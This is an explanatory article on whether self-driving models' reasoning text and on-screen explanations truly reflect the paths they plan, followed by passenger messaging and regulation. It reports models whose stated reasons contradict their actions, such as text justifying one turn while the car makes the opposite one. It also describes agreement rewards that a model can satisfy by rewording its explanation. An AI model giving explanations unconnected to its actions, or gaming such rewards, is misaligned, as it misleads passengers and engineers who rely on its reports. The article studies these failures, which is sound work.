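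Without retraining the model, the method reduced the share of paths that entered the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5% when given the obstacle's exact position and size. All the remaining failures happened at 8 metres, where there was too little room to stop. In the 24 replanning scenes, collisions fell from 13 to zero. Since the same model could produce safe stops, the researchers concluded that the information about the obstacle had too little influence on the path.

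A real car would not have the obstacle's exact position and size. When the researchers instead used the model's own internal representation to estimate the obstacle's distance, the correction still reduced the failure rate at new simulated sites from 65.0% to 11.7%. But the estimator became unreliable in a different simulator, and after they refitted it, it still had trouble distinguishing stopped vehicles from moving ones.

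The correction makes the path respond to the obstacle but does not make it depend on the reasoning text. If the model wrote "Keep lane, the road is clear" and the correction stopped the car, the explanation would still be wrong. In Motional's cyclist test, too, a separate safety mechanism stopped the car for a reason the planner was not using.

The problem may not be limited to Alpamayo. Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words. It chose to slow or stop in 12% of scenes with an obstacle and 12% of matching scenes without one, even though it often described the stopped vehicle. The two models differ in too many ways for these results to show that they fail for the same reason.

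### Planning without reasoning

If a model's path depends on its reasoning, a version trained without reasoning should plan worse. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 samples of real driving. They scored each version's three-second plans out of 100.

| What the model had | Score |
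|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, and motion and route data | 92.56 |
| Images, and motion and route data | 92.58 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 |
| Reasoning and images only | 54.56 |

Neither the reasoning nor the images improved the score. The models did well mainly by extending the car's recent motion, which is often a good guess for the next three seconds. This shortcut can score well on a benchmark made up largely of ordinary driving, but it would fail when a child runs into the road.

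Song and colleagues edited the reasoning text of a single model, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as only comparing trained models. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A benchmark score could miss small changes in the path, but it should have dropped much further if the model had carried out the wrong decisions.

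In their most striking test, the researchers reversed the sideways part of the car's recent motion but left the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre reversed too, but the text still gave reasons for the original direction. This happened in every output the researchers inspected from one of their models. A passenger in such a car could read a sensible explanation for turning left while the car turned right.

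Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning text is a by-product of training that has little effect on the plan. That fits their models, but it isn't true of every VLA, because changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text affected its plans. Alpamayo 1.5 also responded more consistently than Alpamayo R1, which has a similar design but lacked later training to align its reasoning with its actions. Such training may therefore strengthen the link between reasoning and driving.

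### Research models and working robotaxis

None of these experiments tested the software in a working robotaxi. The researchers mostly used models they could download or train themselves, because they had to insert text partway through a model's computation or read its internal representations. An outside auditor would need a company's cooperation to do the same with its driving model.

Much of the evidence also comes from simulation. All the hazards in the study by Cercola and colleagues were synthetic, because recordings of real driving rarely show a moving car still heading towards a stationary obstacle. The 58.1% figure is the share of planned paths that entered an obstacle in scenes designed to test braking, so it is not a crash rate.

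A robotaxi may also have safeguards that these models lack. Waymo, for example, has a separate layer that checks every proposed path. This layer could stop the car before a bad path caused a collision, but it could also make the car brake for reasons that might not appear in the reasoning text.

A company that wants to show reasoning text to passengers would therefore have to run these tests on its complete driving system. It would also have to repeat them after each major update, since even two versions of Alpamayo responded differently to the same edits.

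## Building explanations out of the decision process

Editing a model's text or images can show that its stated reason had little effect on its driving, but only after the model has been built. Some researchers instead try to design the system so that it cannot choose a path without using the things it names in its explanation. Others train a model on reasons that a planner actually used, or reward it when its explanation matches its path.

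### A planner that can use only named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, produced the display in Motional's tests. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026. The researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing machine-learning planner, which then works in three steps:

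1. The planner generates candidate paths, such as continuing or stopping, and computes an internal representation of each one.
2. A concept layer turns each representation into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner gives each path a final score, using only its concept scores, and selects the path with the highest score.

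In symbols, for candidate path $i$,

$$c_i = g(h_i), \qquad s_i = f(c_i), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i s_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the internal representation, $g$ is the concept layer, $c_i$ is the list of concept scores, $f$ is the final scoring component and $i^*$ is the chosen path. The explanation comes from $c_i$, which is also the only input to $f$, whereas a caption model has no such connection to the path.

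Suppose the final score is the "making progress" score, minus twice the stopped-vehicle score, minus three times the cyclist score. The numbers and the "making progress" concept are invented for this example.

| Candidate path | Making progress | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | −0.73 |
| Stop | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |

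The planner chooses to stop. If an engineer lowers the continuing path's stopped-vehicle score from 0.80 to 0.10, that path's final score rises to 0.67 and the planner chooses to continue. This shows that the stopped-vehicle concept decided the outcome. The real scoring component is learned and may be more complicated than a weighted sum, but the same test would work.

A concept can score high without being the reason for an action. If "close to cyclist" scored 0.90 for both paths in this example, it would lower both final scores equally and could not affect the choice. A display that lists the highest-scoring concepts could therefore name one that made no difference.

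According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concept layer would not make the car drive worse. Tomov reports a difference of less than 1% in driving performance compared with leading driving algorithms.

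### What the display changed for people

In the traffic-cone test, the safety driver blamed the cone for the stop, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The car still stopped without the cone, which ruled out the driver's explanation but did not prove that the phantom vehicle was the cause. To test that, an engineer would have to lower the stopped-vehicle score and see whether the planner chose to continue, as in the invented example.

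The cyclist test exposed a more dangerous misunderstanding. The car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that emergency braking stopped the car when it got too close. The consistent stops gave the safety driver good reason to think that the planner was responding to the cyclist.

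All of those stops looked like successes from the outside. A safety driver who knew about the low concept score could slow down or take over earlier instead of relying on the backup, and an engineer would know to fix the planner.

In another road test, involving parked cars, the team ran a version of CW-Net in parallel with the planner. The concept scores in that version did not determine the car's path, so its explanations were post hoc. The test can help show whether safety drivers find the concepts useful, but it is not evidence that the concepts caused the car's behavior.

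MIT News reports that the road tests in the published work took place on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. Either way, the tests covered only a few situations with a trained safety driver, so they cannot show how often the display would help on ordinary trips.

The researchers also ran an online study with 120 people, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. In the preprint, participants' average agreement with an incorrect account of the car's behaviour was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. MIT News reports that the explanations made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

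How well people predict the car's behaviour is a better measure than their trust or satisfaction, because a soothing but empty message should not improve their predictions. But an explanation can help people without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. People who believed whatever the display showed would also abandon an incorrect account.

### How far CW-Net's causal claim holds

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". Tomov makes a broader claim, writing that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. That was not true in Motional's own cyclist test, where a rule-based backup braked while the planner was choosing a different path. CW-Net can explain the planner's choice, but the vehicle may do something else.

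The low cyclist score also didn't show whether the perception system had missed the cyclist or had detected the cyclist and the planner had failed to use that information. Tomov says the car was detecting the cyclist properly. An engineer needs the perception record to tell these faults apart, and a log of which component controlled the brakes to know that the planner did not stop the car.

Another problem is whether each concept means what its label says. The preprint reports a concept precision of 23%, meaning that when the layer flagged a concept, the concept was present according to the labels less than a quarter of the time. This sounds worse than it may be, because even a fairly good detector has low precision for something rare. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 scenes. A detector that finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 3% of the remaining 9,900 scenes has a precision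 of

$$\frac{90}{90 + 297} \approx 23\%$$

The published version may also have higher precision. But at 23% precision, most alerts about a concept would be false, and a safety driver would soon have to decide which to ignore.

An explanation can be faithful even when the alert is false. If a wrong stopped-vehicle score makes the planner stop, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly reports the planner's mistake, as in Case D. The explanation is misleading if the score also contains information unrelated to stopped vehicles.

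Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true label of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's internal value for it and $Y$ is the outcome the model predicts. $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means the model's value for the concept reveals more about the outcome than the true label does.

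For example, a "close to cyclist" score might be 0.02 on dry roads and 0.04 on wet ones. Both would look like "no cyclist" on a display, but the final scoring component could learn to slow the car when the score was 0.04. The score would then cause the slowing, as the design guarantees, but the real reason would be the wet road rather than a nearby cyclist.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak. Leakage does not directly harm a model's performance, so ordinary performance tests may not reveal it.

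CW-Net may therefore lose little driving performance because its concepts cover nearly everything the planner needs, or because the concept scores carry extra information that keeps the driving good. The precision of only 23% is a reason to test the second possibility.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two suitable tests, although it applies them to classifying images. In the first, researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels no longer contain information about the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. In the second, they replace the model's detailed concept values with standard ones based on the correct labels. If accuracy drops, the model was using other information in the original values. One of the methods they tested leaked strongly because its final component used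 extra information in the continuous concept values.

To apply the shuffled-label test to a driving planner, researchers would retrain CW-Net with labels such as "close to cyclist" assigned to the wrong scenes. If the car still drove almost as well, the names on its display would explain very little. In the second test, they would replace every cyclist score with one of two standard values, for present or absent, and check whether the planner's choices changed.

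Researchers can also look for concepts in an already trained planner. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) splits the internal activity of an end-to-end driving model into components that people can interpret, then links those components to the scores of individual candidate paths. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but someone still has to decide what each component means, and a component that responds to cyclists might also respond to something else.

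### Reasons taken from a planner's own calculations

CW-Net's concept scores are part of the calculation that selects the path. A VLA's reasoning text depends on what its developers trained it to write, usually explanations that someone produced after the event.

For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA has annotators study the two seconds before a decision to identify possible causes, and only then watch the next six seconds to see what the vehicle did. For a reaction such as braking, the decision point is normally half a second before the vehicle starts to respond, so annotators can't blame a pedestrian who appeared after the braking began. They also have to prefer the immediate cause, so if the vehicle is second in the queue at a red light, they give the stopped car ahead as the reason.

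People check or write roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produce the rest. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to assess the labels through true-or-false questions, and GPT-5's assessments agreed with people's 92% of the time. But neither people nor GPT-5 can observe why the recorded vehicle slowed, so they infer a reason from the scene and the vehicle's motion. The labels are therefore plausible explanations of someone else's driving.

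In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead take the reasons from rule-based planners, which follow explicit steps that software can log. One of the three planners they used generates candidate paths, rejects those that fail safety or progress checks, scores the rest and selects one. The researchers recorded these steps without changing them and converted each log into text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision.

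A label might state that a cyclist is ahead, that keeping the current speed would leave too small a gap, and that the planner therefore rejected that path and chose to slow down. Unlike Alpamayo-R1's labels, this label would faithfully explain the path it accompanies, because the same calculation produced both the label and the path.

Gao and colleagues used these pairs of text and path to train Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. The data came from 520 simulated scenarios, with separate scenarios for testing. They compared versions trained with no reasoning, with a concise account of each decision, and with a detailed account that also described the rejected candidates. The error below is the average distance between the model's path and the rule-based planner's over three seconds. A miss is a path whose error exceeds a set limit.

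| Training text | Error, 3 cameras | Misses, 3 cameras | Error, 8 cameras | Misses, 8 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

The reasoning clearly helped the model reproduce the planner's paths, and the concise version provided most of the benefit. Song and colleagues found no such gain in their models, so the source and content of the reasoning text may matter.

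Gao and colleagues' description of the reasoning as tied to the action "by construction" is true only of the training labels. The rule-based planner used the logged steps to choose its path. The new model takes in camera images and writes similar steps before it outputs a path, but it could compute that path directly from the images. Learning to write the steps might help the model interpret a scene without making the path depend on the text. To test whether the path does depend on it, a tester could change "reject keeping speed" to "accept keeping speed" in the model's text and see whether the path changes.

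The model may also learn to give reasons it has no evidence for. For example, a simulator can give a rule-based planner information about a cyclist who is behind a van and hidden from every camera. Training a model to mention that cyclist would teach it to guess.

The choice of planner matters too. One of the three planners was designed mainly for following cars and changing lanes and handled turns and junctions badly, so a model trained only on that planner missed about 30% of the time. Gao and colleagues therefore chose the best planner for each type of scene. A model can still learn to explain a bad decision accurately, and the study measured how closely the model matched the planners' paths, not how safely it drove.

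### Stated decisions that constrain the path

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) focuses on the link between the words and the path, which Neuro-Symbolic Drive leaves untested. The model first states one of four decisions about speed (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as stopping within 16 metres or slowing to 4 metres per second. A separate component converts the decision and target into a numerical code, which the path generator uses along with its own representation of the scene.

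Feeding the decision to the path generator is not enough to make it obey. Ordinary training data contains one decision and one correct path for each scene. Let $P(x,c)$ be a path generator that takes the scene $x$ and a decision $c$, and let $c^*(x)$ be the recorded driver's decision in that scene. Another generator could ignore the decision it receives:

$$P'(x,c) = P(x,c^*(x))$$

$P$ and $P'$ would have the same error on the training data, because the only decision they receive there is $c^*(x)$. Minimizing that error therefore does not favor the generator that follows the decision it is given.

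Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding other decisions for the same scene. If the recorded driver kept their speed, the researchers also created paths in which the car slowed, stopped or accelerated along the same route. They excluded decisions that would cause a collision or break certain traffic rules. The model then had to produce different paths from the same images, with only the stated decision to distinguish them.

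They measured disagreement with a fixed rule. A path counts as stopping if its final speed is below 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise, it counts as slowing or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as keeping speed if it does not. If $\Phi(a_t)$ is the decision this rule reads from the path $a_t$ and $d_t$ is the decision the model stated, the rate of disagreement over $N$ moments is

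$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Phi(a_t) \neq d_t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The researchers compared the stated decision with both the path the model planned and the path the car then drove. These are the results for three models on the same ten simulated routes.

| Model | Decision disagreed with planned path | Decision disagreed with driven path |
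|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

The researchers based Commit2Drive on a model called MindDrive. In one simulated scene, MindDrive's stated decision was to maintain speed, but its planned path had the car accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian.

When the researchers forced a different decision on Commit2Drive, its planned path followed that decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The low figure for Commit2Drive's planned paths is therefore not just a result of the decision and the path both happening to suit the scene. A version trained without the extra decisions followed every forced decision in only 32.4% of scenes. These results are much stronger evidence that a stated decision controls a path than Manalu and colleagues found for the models they tested.

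SimLingo carried out explicit instructions from outside 94% to 100% of the time, but when the researchers replaced its own commentary with a different decision, its path followed the replacement only 32% of the time on average. A demonstration of a car obeying spoken commands is therefore poor evidence that the car acts on its own explanations.

The last column of the table is more important to passengers because they experience the driven path and never see the planned one. Commit2Drive's stated decision disagreed with what the car did over the next few seconds more than half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.18, compared with 0.64 for SimLingo. Commit2Drive makes a new plan at every step, so it can state "slow", plan to slow, and replace that plan a moment later. A message based on one step could therefore be wrong by the time the passenger had read it,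 even if it was faithful when it appeared.

Commit2Drive also covers only speed, and knowing that the model decided to slow doesn't explain why. Before deciding, the model receives a list of short statements from its perception system about traffic lights and nearby objects. If that system misclassifies a cyclist as a car, the decision may be based on the error. Even if the cyclist is classified correctly, the model may have slowed for something else on the list. To check, a tester would have to remove the cyclist from the list and see whether the decision changed.

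The reason is easier to establish when a rule makes the decision. Zhang and colleagues added rules for red lights and imminent collisions, which could override the language model without retraining it. The path matched the rule's decision in 7,372 of 7,375 cases. An explanation that named the rule and what triggered it would give the actual reason for the plan, although the perception system could still have misread the light.

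Making the words control the path did not make the car drive worse overall. Commit2Drive scored 78.50 on a simulated driving benchmark, while MindDrive scored 73.24 on the same computer and 78.04 in its published results. The researchers do not enforce agreement between the words and the path while the car is driving, but they point out that software could use the same fixed rule to detect the remaining mismatches as they happen.

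### Rewarding agreement between text and path

A simpler approach is to let the model write freely and reward it in training when its text and path agree. *Alpamayo-R1* includes a reward of this kind. *WorkDrive* (2026), a method for driving through roadworks, uses

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first term is 1 if the output has its reasoning, manoeuvre and path in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The second measures whether the stated manoeuvre matches the direction the path curves.

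A model rewarded for agreement between its words and its path can increase the reward by changing either one. The driving would depend more on the text only if the model changed its path to match its words, not if it changed its words to match the path it was going to take anyway. The measure of agreement can also introduce errors if it ignores bends in the road, as the endpoint check by Manalu and colleagues does.

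Yu and colleagues point out that rewards like these do not check whether the reasoning is reliable once the car is driving. A model can earn full reward for agreement by writing "slow for the cyclist" and then slowing, even when there is no cyclist.

Foutter and colleagues tried to close that gap by checking more of the explanation. They trained a model called Pinocchio to judge five links between the images, the text and the path, and then rewarded a driving model for passing those checks as well as for planning accurately. They trained the driving model on American scenarios and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. The table gives the share of outputs that passed each check with three kinds of training.

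| Check | Imitation only | With reward for accurate paths | With Pinocchio's reward too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description fits the images | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Stated manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Path fits the stated manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
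| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

Before training with rewards began, the stated manoeuvre matched its justification 95% of the time, but the scene description matched the images less than half the time. Coherent reasoning is therefore weak evidence of accurate reasoning. Someone reading only the text could have noticed a justification that didn't fit the description, but would have needed the images to tell whether the description was right.

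Pinocchio's reward improved the model's results on every check, but its paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the model rewarded only for accuracy. The gain was smaller when compared with a model rewarded for reasoning that resembled an expert's. That model passed all five checks 57.5% of the time and described the scene more accurately than the model trained with Pinocchio.

Pinocchio's scores may also be inflated. Foutter and colleagues trained it on labels produced by Google's Gemini, which also graded the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini tends to score highly. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Gemini's judgements agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases on a sample of 100.

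In the researchers' test with artificial hazards, the model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its text and its path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the test had 66 scenes, so the difference is between about five successes and three.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose path depends on each step of its reasoning will pass all of their checks, provided the checks themselves are accurate. They acknowledge that passing does not prove this dependence, because a model can write perfectly consistent text and compute its path without using that text. Showing that the text affects the path requires changing the text, as Zhang and colleagues did when they forced different decisions on Commit2Drive.

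Making the planned path follow the model's text more closely can also make the driving worse. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) gives two examples. In one, the text calls for a lane change that isn't available in the scene, and the model follows the text away from the recorded path. In the other, the text is correct, but following it at full strength puts the planned path far ahead of the recorded drive.

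The method adjusts how strongly the text influences each step of the path calculation. A weight of 0 removes the influence, 1 leaves the original model unchanged, and 2 amplifies it. In both examples, reducing the influence improved the plan. But a passenger's screen could show the same text at any weight, even one at which the text had almost no effect on the car. An engineer would need a log of the weights to know how much the displayed text had influenced the path.

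## Deciding what to tell passengers

An operator can test how often its explanations are wrong, but some errors will remain, so it still has to choose how much to claim and when. It can say nothing about driving decisions, keep its messages general, name specific objects, show how unsure the software is, answer only when a passenger asks, or report after the ride once someone has checked the logs. Many services will combine these options. Waymo's screen, for example, shows objects throughout the ride but gives a reason only for some stops.

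What to tell passengers depends partly on what they can do with the information. A robotaxi passenger can ask the car to pull over, contact support and decide when to open the door. "Wait, cyclist passing on the right" could prevent an injury as someone reaches for the handle, and the warning is just as useful if the car has mistaken a scooter for a bicycle. A passenger can do almost nothing with "Slowing for a cyclist" in the middle of a ride, so that message is useful mainly as reassurance or as a way to catch an error.

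### Silence and vague messages

An operator can avoid giving passengers false explanations by giving none. It may not lose much trust either, because Du and colleagues found that explanations clearly increased trust only when they came before the action, and a real car often can't provide them that early.

When a car doesn't explain its actions, people supply their own reasons. Motional's safety driver was trained and paying attention, and still blamed a traffic cone for stops it didn't cause. A passenger has less information, and can nearly always find an innocent explanation on a busy street. Without an explanation from the car, passengers also find it harder to tell an ordinary wait from a fault, and so to know when to call support. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues argue that cars need to communicate well to ease the discomfort of having no control.

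An operator can partly answer this objection by announcing actions without giving reasons, as in "Stopping here briefly" or "Changing lane". The operator can check these messages against vehicle data, and passengers at least learn that the action was intentional.

An abstract message such as "Slowing for a road user ahead" stays true even when the software confuses a cyclist with a pedestrian, and the passenger may not care which it was. But it also keeps the passenger from noticing the mistake. In the simulator study by Omeiza and colleagues, abstract messages did not make people feel safer than specific messages with few errors did.

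They also cite earlier research in which placebo explanations, which only look like explanations, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. An operator could therefore add vague messages and see its ratings improve without learning whether the messages inform anyone. A message that is vague about the object can also still give the wrong cause. If the car slowed for a blind bend, "Slowing for a road user ahead" is as false as "Slowing for a cyclist".

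### Naming the object

A message that names the object class in the perception record gives passengers one of their few clues when the software has misidentified something. Their complaints can then help engineers find the fault.

Even good software will produce a steady supply of these clues. If each message has an independent 95% chance of naming the right object, the chance of at least one error in a ride with 20 messages is

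$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

At 99% accuracy, it is still about 18%. Many of the errors will be trivial, such as calling a van a bus, but passengers have no good way to tell which ones matter.

The strongest objection is that this detail can alarm passengers, as it did in Omeiza's simulator, when their only real remedy in a robotaxi is to end the ride. That is a good reason not to report every minor error, but a weaker reason to hide serious ones. If an operator's error rate would frighten its passengers, its vehicles have a perception problem that rewording the explanations won't fix.

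One compromise is to show only the distinctions that affect how the car drives. The screen could call vans, buses and cars "vehicles" but keep cyclists and pedestrians separate, because the software predicts their movements differently. This would remove most of the van-and-bus errors and leave the more dangerous errors visible.

The right amount of detail may also vary during a ride. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) found that the effect of a wrong explanation depends on the driving context, and argued for messages that adapt to the situation and the person. An operator could reasonably leave out a routine message on an empty road, but switching to vaguer words whenever traffic becomes dangerous would hide errors when they matter most.

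### Showing uncertainty

Designers could have the display show the software's confidence level instead of choosing between the labels "cyclist" and "road user". The experiments on this idea are encouraging, but their participants could take over the driving.

In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. Only one of the two groups saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. That group took control faster when they needed to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less, which the researchers interpret as better-calibrated trust.

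Omeiza and colleagues describe two later studies, both published by Kunze and others in 2019. The first used an animated heartbeat with several levels of uncertainty, which helped operators calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. The second presented the information in operators' peripheral vision, so they didn't have to keep checking the instruments while watching the road. This reduced their workload and improved their takeovers.

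People may need a display like this because they don't always infer the software's limits. In research that Tekkesinoglu and colleagues review, drivers quickly adjusted their trust when a car clearly showed its limitations, but in another experiment fog did not significantly change drivers' trust.

Passengers without a steering wheel cannot take over, so faster takeovers do not help them. They might benefit from a better sense of when to worry, but these experiments did not measure that. Helldin's display also showed the car's overall ability to drive in snow, which is different from uncertainty about whether a particular object is a cyclist.

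Passengers can easily confuse the probability that something is there with the probability that the software has classified it correctly. Suppose the software gives an object a 60% chance of being a cyclist and a 35% chance of being a pedestrian. The chance that somebody is there is then 95%, which may be enough for the car to slow down. A passenger who sees "Cyclist: 60%" could reasonably think the car has a 40% chance of failing to detect the person.

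Confidence percentages also have to be calibrated, and they may be least reliable in the conditions where people most need them. Mammen and colleagues' tests with glare suggest that a model's confidence may stay high while its accuracy falls, so a display based on that confidence could reassure people when the model is more likely to be wrong. Safety drivers and remote staff can learn what the percentages mean and act on them, but for passengers a change of wording is probably better than a number.

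An operator then needs a rule for when to name the class. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the class is right, $b$ the benefit of naming it correctly rather than using an abstract word, and $c$ the harm of naming it wrongly. Naming the class is worthwhile when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong name does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 75%, and the object in the example is still described as a "road user". The operator has to estimate $b$ and $c$. If it counts every complaint as harm and ignores the benefit of passengers spotting real errors, it will set the threshold too high.

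### Answers on request and after the ride

A vehicle that explains its decisions only when asked does not interrupt passengers who would rather read or sleep. But the experiments by Molaei and colleagues suggested that people rarely ask about errors they have no reason to suspect.

The assistant also has to answer from data recorded at the time of the event, because a passenger might ask about a stop two minutes after it happens, when the camera view is completely different. An assistant without driving data, such as Waymo's, can't give a reason, but it could still save the time of the event and reply, "I can't tell why the car stopped. I've marked this moment for someone to check."

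A report after the ride can be the most accurate option. Staff have time to align the clocks, find out whether a backup system braked, include any advice from remote assistance and replay the scene without the object named in the explanation. But the report comes too late to help during the ride, and the company is checking its own work. Cruise's uncorrected statement about the San Francisco crash shows the risk. An outside auditor should therefore be able to choose a sample of the reports to examine.

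Staff can't review every stop on every ride, so they could start with events that passengers flagged, emergency stops and a random selection of ordinary manoeuvres. If the explanation on the screen doesn't match the logs, the company should send the passenger a correction. Otherwise someone who accepted a false explanation will go on believing it.

### One detection, four messages

In this example, the software has classed the same object, 25 metres ahead in the car's lane, as a cyclist with 60% confidence, and the car slows. The operator could show passengers any of these messages.

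| Message | Evidence needed for it to be honest |
|---|---|
| "Slowing down" | Speed data confirm that the car is slowing |
| "Slowing for a road user ahead" | The software detected the object before deciding to slow, calibrated probabilities make it very likely to be a road user, and the object caused the slowing |
| "Slowing for a cyclist ahead" | The same evidence about timing and cause, plus a calibrated probability of "cyclist" high enough to state as a fact |
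| "Slowing for someone ahead, probably a cyclist" | The same evidence about timing and cause, a high combined probability of a cyclist or pedestrian, and proof that about 60% of objects with this score really are cyclists |

The third message isn't honest here, even if the object turns out to be a cyclist. The fourth is the most informative honest message, but an operator should first test how passengers understand "probably", because some may take it to mean 60% and others 90%.

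The message "Slowing down for cyclist ahead" claims that the cyclist caused the braking. Most people would still infer that if the word "for" were removed and the message read "Slowing down. Cyclist ahead." Nobody can replay the scene without the cyclist while the car is braking, so evidence about the cause has to come from tests on similar earlier events and from whatever the planner logged this time.

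A sensible default for a robotaxi would be to announce the action and draw nearby objects using the classes in the perception record. The text would give a cause only when the planner had logged which object limited the car's speed and counterfactual tests had shown those log entries to be reliable. Passengers could ask for more explanation and receive a checked answer later. This default would leave many stops unexplained, which some passengers will dislike, but it would keep the software's errors visible without presenting guesses as reasons.

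### What the law requires

Vehicle rules contain several duties to inform passengers, but these mostly concern failures and emergencies, not routine messages such as "Slowing for a cyclist". A duty to be accurate, however, applies to whatever a company tells passengers, including things it didn't have to say.

Operators in the EU can't choose to tell passengers nothing, because the approval rules for driverless vehicles require some information. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), occupants must receive adequate information "wherever needed for safe operation" and about safety hazards. The vehicle must alert them to a major failure as soon as it detects one, and signal when it is going to stop because of a problem. Passengers must also be able to request a stop and, if remote staff are part of the safety design, to call those staff by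 audio and video.

None of these provisions requires an explanation of an ordinary manoeuvre. The vehicle must record certain events, such as emergency manoeuvres, with a reason "as appropriate", but the European Commission leaves the rules on access to that record to other EU and national laws. The manufacturer must also write a manual with instructions for occupants, but the people who must be able to get it include owners, operators and authorities, not passengers. The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 to cover automated valet parking in more detail, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*.

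UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving should take effect in January 2027, according to a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that this regulation and a parallel global one rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Authorities could ask a company to include evidence about its passenger messages in its safety case, but that would not be the same as requiring the messages to be faithful.

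The draft global text required immediate feedback on whether an attempt to switch the system on had worked, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026, four countries and a European road-safety group proposed also requiring the system to tell the user promptly if it abandoned the process of switching itself off, and to give the reason. The proposal would create a duty to explain, but to someone who may be about to drive.

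China has gone further towards binding rules. Its mandatory standard for automated driving applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the industry ministry said national standards would strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to help prevent misuse. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on how vehicles communicate with people, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

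Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and the government's 2025 timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Act creates offences for withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information, and for marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. Neither offence is aimed at incorrect on-screen messages in cars that can drive themselves.

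The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, leaves most requirements for AI in road vehicles to vehicle law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing future vehicle rules. Separately, the Act requires providers of conversational assistants, including those in the cabin, to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. An assistant could meet this requirement and still give a made-up reason for braking. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, has since entered into force, so operators should check these provisions against the amended text.

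The closest match to faithfulness is the definition of transparency in IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering body IEEE approved in 2021. It defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour. The standard sets levels of transparency for different groups. For users, the lower levels involve manuals and training, a middle level lets them ask why the system has just done something, and the highest calls for continuous explanations that adapt to the person. Companies decide which level to aim for.

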